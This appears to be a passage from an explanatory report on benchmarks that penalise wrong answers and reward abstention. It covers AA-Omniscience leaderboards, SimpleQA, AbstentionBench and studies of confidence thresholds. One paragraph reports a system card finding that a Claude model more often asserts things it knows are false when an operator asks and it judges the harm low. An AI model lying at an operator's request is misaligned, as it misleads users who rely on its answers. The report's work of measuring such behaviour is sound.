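Before each question, Artificial Analysis names the topic and asks the model for only the answer. It also tells the model that saying it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, is better than answering wrong. This is somewhere between an open and a closed rubric, because the prompt discloses that errors are worse than abstentions but not that the penalty for an error is exactly one point. Without that figure, the model can't work out that it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that took the instruction to mean "answer only when certain" would lose points by skipping questions it was more than 50% sure of.

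A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for this because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. Its grading instructions are more lenient towards hedged guesses than SimpleQA's. In one worked example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the correct answer, but the reply is graded "not attempted", so the model neither gains nor loses points. The instructions are stricter about precision, so if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, "1.5" is graded incorrect.

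The headline figure is the net score, here on a scale from −100 to 100, and a partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Any two of the three figures give the third, because

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy),

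with everything in percentages. The product on the right is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. In the tables below, figures marked "about" come from this identity, so they can be off by a point or so through rounding.

### The first results

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave more wrong answers than right ones and would have scored at least as high by answering nothing. The label "high" after GPT-5 means the model was set to reason for longer before answering.

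| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus gave slightly fewer right answers than Grok 4 or GPT-5 but came first because it gave far fewer wrong ones. The bottom two rows show a limitation of the score. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher because it attempted fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about 58% of the time, compared with about 56% for GPT-5, so users had almost the same reason to doubt an answer from either model. Haiku's abstentions spare users some errors but don't make its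 remaining answers any more reliable.

The overall ranking also hid differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. For a hospital or a law firm, the score in its own field is probably a better guide than the overall score. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and the scores barely changed, so small differences between models are unlikely to come from random variation between runs.

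### A year of rising scores

The highest net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in ten months, before Artificial Analysis replaced the questions.

| Leaderboard | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| 16 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

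On each of these dates, the most accurate model did not have the highest net score, but the two rankings sometimes agree. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place within days of the launch, with a net score of 13. Its hallucination rate was 88%, worse than GPT-5's, but it led because its accuracy of 53% was far above the previous best. With an error penalty of one point, a model can still reach the top by answering more questions correctly while guessing just as freely.

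GPT-5.5 ranks higher on accuracy than on net score. When OpenAI released it in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy the benchmark had recorded, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). It came third on net score on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain.

| Model, April 2026 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
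|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | 50% | about 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% | 20 |

About 39% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were wrong, excluding partially correct ones, so the 86% is not its share of false answers. The share was about 30% for each of the other two models. By this measure, GPT-5.5 was clearly the least reliable of the three, although it had the highest accuracy.

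The order of the other two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, is less settled. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one. A model's score would then be the average of its accuracy and its net score, which would give Gemini 44, GPT-5.5 about 38 and Opus about 36, moving GPT-5.5 up to second place. On the original scale, GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis attributes most of that gain to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

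Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gained almost nothing on net score despite record accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. These figures imply that the shares of questions answered correctly and incorrectly each rose by about 1.8 percentage points. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the changes cancel out. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on plain accuracy but would score lower with any penalty above one point.

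The Fable scores partly reflect answers from other models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, it goes to an older Claude model, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable with this fallback on. When Fable 5 came out in June with a net score of 40, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks went to the older model, mostly scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output. Ordinary users' requests are filtered too, so this may be the fairer way to test a deployed product, but it makes the score a poorer measure of Fable's own knowledge.

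MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the September leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain, but it was not near the top of either of the other rankings. A rate that low means the model abstained on nearly all the questions it could not answer, however many there were.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, although Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. Scores from the two versions are therefore not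 comparable.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in November 2026 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies an accuracy of about 59%.

Carbon and Fable 5.1 are only eight points apart, but they behave quite differently. Carbon answered about 5% of the questions wrong, and Fable 5.1 about 22%. Among answers that were either right or wrong, roughly one in fourteen of Carbon's was wrong, compared with one in four of Fable 5.1's. Carbon also left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, while Fable 5.1 left only about a tenth. A user who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more right answers, but someone who acts on answers without checking them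 should strongly prefer Carbon. If each error lost three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must have been below 50%. Argon was more cautious than Carbon, but the one-point penalty was too small for the errors Argon avoided to make up for the right answers it missed.

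Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a sample. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Outsiders can therefore use the sample to estimate a model's overall score. Developers could still train on the published questions after launch, and a later gap between the two scores would be a sign of this.

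Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released another model in November that is not among these leaders. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. The ranking may not have included them yet, so the order on net score may already have changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, but a model's place in that index is not a measure of its net score. The index combines nine tests of general capability and doesn't use the net score. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of it, with accuracy weighted at 10% and the avoidance of hallucination at 5%.

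### Other tests that count abstentions

The other main public tests are SimpleQA, its successor SimpleQA Verified, and AbstentionBench, a collection of mostly unanswerable questions. They differ from AA-Omniscience in how heavily they penalize errors and in how much the model is told about the scoring.

| Test | Cost of a wrong answer | What the model learns about the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | One point, the same as a right answer earns | That abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much |
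| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | None in accuracy, and a variable amount in the F-score | Nothing |
| AbstentionBench | A missed abstention, if the question has no answer | Nothing in the standard test |

The first SimpleQA results, from 2024, showed a split between accuracy and net score like GPT-5.5's. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o had higher accuracy and a slightly higher F-score, but its net score was −23, compared with −7 for Claude. AA-Omniscience later adopted the fixed penalty that the SimpleQA paper had suggested.

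Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, built SimpleQA Verified after finding wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original SimpleQA. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and improved the grading instructions. Wrong reference answers are a particular problem for a test that penalises errors, because a correct answer can then score worse than an abstention. However, SimpleQA Verified kept the F-score as its headline measure, so the mild incentive to guess remains. When the benchmark was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, at 55.6.

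Developers have also begun to report net scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model, states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found much the same change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When an operator's instructions ask it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. The net score does not measure this behavior, because tests of factual recall do not include instructions to lie.

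Benchmarks of longer tasks can penalize errors without rewarding abstention. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. A blank page also gets no credit, so a model can't improve its score by withholding work that may be wrong. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on business projects lasting several simulated weeks, lets a model declare a task impossible, but the instructions forbid using this option to "escape difficulty". Artificial Analysis thus encourages abstention on factual questions but discourages it on office work, where a model can try again, run code and check its results before submitting them.

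AbstentionBench covers questions that a model could not answer however much it knew. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers or out-of-date information, and measured how often models recognised that they should not answer directly. Among the 20 models they tested, larger ones were hardly better at this. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on the mathematical and scientific questions it targets. A carefully written instruction improved the results but did not remove the problem.

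The finding is consistent with Shi and colleagues' experiments with training on mathematics. However, it comes from models available in the first half of 2025, and it doesn't carry over directly to AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer and the model has to judge whether it knows that answer. A model could be good at noticing a missing detail in a word problem and still invent the date of a court case.

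## Does abstaining show that a model knows its limits?

An abstention helps a user only if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. A model that abstains at random gives fewer answers, but the same share of them are wrong. Abstention-aware scores can therefore predict reliability only if models abstain mainly on questions they would get wrong. In most experiments they do, to some extent, but how often they abstain depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

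### Willingness and discrimination

A penalised score combines a model's willingness to answer with its discrimination, which is how well it separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose models D, E and F face the same 100 questions, and each would get 50 right if forced to answer them all.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80 | 40 | 40 |
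| Right | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct given attempted | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Net score | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| Right answers withheld | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 18 | 46 | 34 |

D and E differ only in their willingness to answer. Both are most confident about the same 40 questions and would get 36 of them right. E answers only those 40, while D also answers the next 40 and gets 12 of them right. E and F are equally willing to answer but differ in discrimination, because F is worse at choosing questions it can get right. F abstains three times as often as D, yet its answers are no more reliable.

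Most benchmark results lack the last two rows because the benchmarks don't ask the model what it would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a best guess after every abstention, then subtracts the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. The result is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if it abstains at random. E gets 0.92 − 0.28 = 0.64 and F gets 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16. D gets only 0.32, although it discriminates as well as E, so the measure compares discrimination fairly only between models that answer about the same number of questions.

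GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were about equally accurate when Kalai and colleagues told them to guess, so they are a real example of models that differ in how readily they answer. Comparing the runs with and without that instruction suggests that GPT-5-mini withheld about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, a targeting score of about 0.46, so its abstentions were far from random. o4-mini abstained too rarely for its abstentions to show much about how well it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

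### How small models respond to a stated threshold

A model that knows its limits should also adjust to the stakes, answering less often as the confidence required to answer rises. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below a threshold *t*. Some prompts added a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates on 500 factual questions.

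| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

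An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room to rise, which could explain why the second row barely changes. But Moon also tested other open models whose abstention rates with the line were between 38% and 66%, and the rates of four of them rose by at most 3.4 points. Other changes of wording also had large effects. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without stating a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

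Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right shouldn't abstain on a question at a threshold of 75% and then answer it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, checkpoints showed this kind of reversal on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions across five thresholds, with an average of 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be noise, and stating a threshold could itself change the model's estimate. With the line, the range was 0.2% to 7.6%, mainly because the models abstained on nearly everything.

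The models estimated their own accuracy poorly, but they also made little use of the threshold when told how likely an answer was to be correct. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it at a given threshold. A model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being correct if the threshold is 50%, and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The result is clearest for OLMo 3, which mostly accepted the stated probability, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 partly relied on their own estimates instead.

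Without the "I abstain" line, all 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline at a threshold of 75%. With the line, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions, but more than 80% of those answers were right, compared with 35% to 61% when they were forced to answer. The models could pick out some questions they were likely to get right, but they did not change their cut-off for answering when the prompt told them to.

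### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can rank its answers but doesn't apply a threshold, a separate program can apply one. Moon first had each model answer every question. In a fresh chat, the model then saw its answer and had to choose "True" or "False". The probability it gave to "True" was the raw estimate. Moon recalibrated these estimates by using questions with known answers to convert each one into an actual success rate. The program released an answer only if its recalibrated estimate exceeded the threshold.

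The table compares this external threshold with the model's own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. Scores are in the centred units, where always abstaining earns 0.

| Threshold | Answered, own decision | Answered, external | Right among answered, own decision | Right among answered, external | Score, own decision | Score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
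| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The program guarantees that the external threshold releases fewer answers as *t* rises. The threshold helped most at 50%, where the models withheld many answers worth giving when they decided for themselves. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, the external estimate was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Its advantage at 50% therefore probably came from answering more questions.

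For the table, Moon recalibrated the estimates on questions from the same collections as the test questions. The method did much worse when the two sources differed. TriviaQA contains general trivia, while PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and things. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored below the always-abstain baseline. It also scored 0.071 below the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104 at a threshold of 50%.

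The same raw estimate evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. An operator who calibrates a threshold on test questions could have this problem when users ask about less familiar subjects. Using the raw estimates without recalibration would not solve it, because they also led to scores below the baseline at 75%.

### Stated penalties and larger models

Larger models respond to the confidence threshold, but not enough. The four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains. This means more than a quarter of their answers were wrong when the prompt asked for at least 75% confidence, and more than a tenth when it asked for 90%.

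The result at 90% is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the one at 75%. Haas and colleagues found that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. With a penalty of 9, even a small share of marking errors can push a careful model's score below zero. Marking errors would have to be very common to explain the result at 75%.

On other kinds of question, the penalty can have almost no effect on how often models abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them smaller or cheaper versions, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose, and explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

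Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for four of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the penalty. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
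| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The large improvements support this, but none of the ten models beat the always-abstain baseline even with the threshold applied for them, so their stated confidence was also a large part of the problem.

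GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence seems to have carried no useful information. Its average confidence was 91%, and its calibration error of 84 points implies that only about 7% of its answers were right. Discarding the least confident answers would have raised that figure if its confidence had been informative, but the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was about 5%. Abstaining below a confidence threshold does not improve accuracy when a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

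In tests by Zong and colleagues, raising the penalty for wrong answers did not make GPT-5 mini withhold more of them. The model was first offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, or *p* > 70%. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead, the threshold rises to 99.4%. The model should have become far more cautious, but the share of wrong answers it withheld went from 48.1% to 47.4%.

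Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a much larger effect: the model withheld 77.6% of its wrong answers. But 40 points is more than a right answer could earn, so the best policy was to abstain on every question, and the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers. It abstained more when the reward was higher, but it did not follow the threshold that the payoffs implied.

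### Prompts that change who gets an answer

A prompt can improve which questions a model declines to answer, as well as how many. Zong and colleagues compared a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain with their own prompt, I-CALM, which has the model give its confidence as a number, states the payoffs and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They used PopQA and made the model guess after each abstention.

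| Model and prompt | Answered | Wrong among answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, simple | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, simple | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, simple | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
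| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

Llama's results are the most striking. With the simple instruction, it abstained on almost every question, which hid a considerable ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With the longer prompt, it withheld more than two-thirds of its wrong answers and gave four-fifths of its right ones.

Llama was still unreliable despite its good discrimination. More than half of the answers it gave with I-CALM were wrong, because it could answer so few of the questions correctly. An operator who cared only about the error rate would prefer the simple prompt, even though it makes the model almost useless.

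The confidence figure appears to help the model abstain more selectively. When Zong and colleagues removed it from the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of questions instead of 56%, and its targeting score fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Still, applying a cut-off to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence gave a slightly better targeting score, 0.48, at the same coverage. For the other two models, the longer prompt did better than the cut-off.

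### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Evidence from inside the models suggests that abstention is linked to confidence and is not only a verbal habit, even though wording affects it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions as multiple choice with four options. They measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

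Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant documents. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The other three models analysed, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, showed a similar pattern. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding applies only to models that abstained often enough to study.

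To test whether Gemma's internal activity affects how often it abstains, the researchers changed that activity directly. They first computed the average difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

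The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal is confidence in the answer. The comparison used the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the signal could partly be a preference for abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

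Even if confidence does cause abstention, a model may still abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right, an improvement of about five points. Assuming the option to abstain did not otherwise change its answers, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

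GPT-4o had much better information about which of its answers were right than these decisions suggest. On a separate set of questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. The prompt may partly explain the poor decisions, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option when in fact they all had one. Gemma's confidence was a weaker guide to whether its answers were right. When the researchers raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

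In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike Moon's small models, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% threshold.

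### Abstentions created by the answer options

Models sometimes abstain simply because the prompt gives them the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" to the options "True" and "False", the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average.

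Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", had almost the same effect. One model's output gave "a placeholder for uncertainty" as the reason for choosing "Cerulean". When Ling and colleagues removed the third option and asked the abstained questions again, the models got about 66% right. The models' outputs had described the questions as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of these abstentions.

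Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models abstain on problems they can solve. That is true of some problems, but fewer than 66% of them, because guessing between true and false succeeds half the time. A model that solved about 32% of the problems and guessed the rest would also get about 66% right. Whether abstaining was a mistake also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A 66% chance of being right justifies answering at a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%, but not at a penalty of 3.

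The models also abstained more often on problems they would have got wrong. Accuracy was about 79% before the third option was added, and the averages imply that the models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered afterwards. The extra option made the models too cautious, but they did not abstain at random. The "Cerulean" result is consistent with this, since an uncertain model may use any spare option to express its uncertainty.

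The effect also depends on the type of question. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" changed accuracy very little. The logic problems may be unusual because "unknown" has a specific meaning in logic, that a statement can be neither proved nor disproved. A model that chooses it may have made a reasoning error rather than abstained for lack of knowledge.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

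A model can abstain on the right questions without any knowledge of itself. Obscure questions are hard for most models, so a model could do fairly well by abstaining whenever a question looks obscure. To test this, Moon trained two versions of OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, one using estimates of its own chance of being right and the other using another model's estimates. The first version was no better than the second at choosing which questions to answer, so Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are generally difficult rather than what it knew itself.

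Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, chose slightly better when it learned from its own estimates, though Moon ran that comparison only once. GPT-4o's confidence also predicted abstention better than question difficulty did. Some models therefore seem to use information about their own state, while others rely on signs of difficulty that another model could also detect.

The distinction matters to someone relying on the answers mainly when the questions change. A general sense of which questions are hard would not help a model detect that it lacks a fact most other models have learned.

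OLMo 3's learned abstention was also fragile. After training, the model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon added an instruction to reply in a few words, it answered at least 93% of them.

### From small models to frontier models

Moon's results do not apply directly to the largest models. On a sample of SimpleQA Verified questions, the four released small models scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining, as the four frontier models had on SimpleQA. But none of the small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models generally adjusted to the threshold. Barely adjusting therefore seems to be a weakness of smaller models, though both groups gave too many wrong answers when the penalty was high.

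Factors other than size also matter. OLMo 2 32B scored well above the baseline at a threshold of 75%, although it also barely changed its abstention rate when the threshold moved. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 on Moon's test with stated probabilities, compared with an average of 0.04 for the small checkpoints, but its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points when it had to judge its own answers. A model can score well because its cut-off happens to suit the penalty, even if it can't adjust that cut-off when the penalty changes.

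The frontier results are also from February 2026, and newer models do better. On AA-Omniscience in November, Gemini 4 Carbon gave so few wrong answers that it would score above the always-abstain baseline even at a penalty of 9. That suggests good discrimination at one level of caution, but the test uses a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether Carbon would answer more freely if errors carried a smaller penalty.

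An abstention rate alone shows how willing a model was to answer under one prompt. Lower error rates among the questions it answers, or forced guesses on those it declines, can show whether it abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Only a test that varies the confidence threshold and the wording of the prompt can show whether the model still abstains on the right questions when the instructions change. Published leaderboards rarely include such a test, so their rankings may partly reflect how each model responds to the benchmark's prompt, which users are unlikely to type.

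## Do the scores follow how capable a model is, or how capable people think it is?

The net score has to follow accuracy to some extent, because accuracy is part of its formula. A strong correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence that the score measures trustworthiness. The more important test is whether it predicts trustworthiness better than accuracy alone does. Blind votes, in which people choose the better of two anonymous replies, also follow capability, but they are only weakly related to whether the replies are true.

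### Knowledge is built into the net score

With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *h* as fractions, the AA-Omniscience net score is

100 × [*A* − *h*(1 − *A*)].

At launch, GPT-5 (high) scored 0.39 − 0.81 × 0.61 = −0.10, or about −10. A successor that knew enough to answer 60% of the questions correctly but guessed just as freely on the rest would score 0.60 − 0.81 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 28. It would gain 38 points without being any more willing to admit ignorance.

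With *h* fixed, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 1 + *h* points to the net score, 1 for the new right answers and *h* for the wrong answers they replace. A model that guesses at everything therefore gains two points per point of accuracy, while a model that never gives a wrong answer gains one.

Accuracy also limits how low or high the score can go:

| Accuracy | Net score if every other answer is wrong | Net score if no answer is wrong |
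|---|---|---|
| 20% | −60 | 20 |
| 40% | −20 | 40 |
| 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 80 |

A model with 80% accuracy still scores 60 if it answers every other question wrong, a score that a model with 40% accuracy can't reach even if it never gives a wrong answer. The hallucination rate also affects the score less as accuracy rises. Lowering it by ten percentage points adds six points to the score at 40% accuracy but only two at 80%.

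The resulting correlation can be large. Suppose a group of models has an average accuracy of 40%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and an average hallucination rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if accuracy and hallucination rate are unrelated in this invented group, the net score correlates with accuracy at about 0.84.

### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

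The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, but that doesn't solve this problem, because the questions that remain are different for each model. A strong model is graded mostly on the hardest questions, and a weak model on a mixture of hard and easy ones.

Suppose a test has 50 questions about famous people and 50 about obscure ones. A weak model can answer 10 of the questions about famous people, a strong model can answer all 50, and neither can answer any about obscure people. When either model doesn't know an answer, it guesses wrongly 80% of the time if the person is famous and 30% of the time if the person is obscure, and otherwise abstains.

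The weak model gives 32 wrong answers about famous people and 15 about obscure ones, so its hallucination rate is 47 out of 90, or 52%. The strong model fails to answer only 50 questions correctly, all about obscure people, and gives wrong answers to 15 of them, so its rate is 30%. It looks more honest only because it knows more. If the guessing rates for famous and obscure people were swapped, the weak model's hallucination rate would be 58% and the strong model's 80%. Extra knowledge can therefore raise or lower the hallucination rate. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models failed to answer correctly, but leaderboard totals are not enough to calculate that.

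Large differences are still informative. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on a family of six Arabic-centred models, plots a measure of knowledge against how often each model abstains on questions it does not answer correctly, using SimpleQA Verified and an Arabic version of it. When set to think for longer, Jais 3 models of every size usually abstained on such questions in both languages. Most of the other open models, and two of the three frontier models, guessed on almost all of them. Differences in which questions each model missed could hardly produce so wide a gap, so the developers' training choices probably explain much of it.

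### Capability indices and model size

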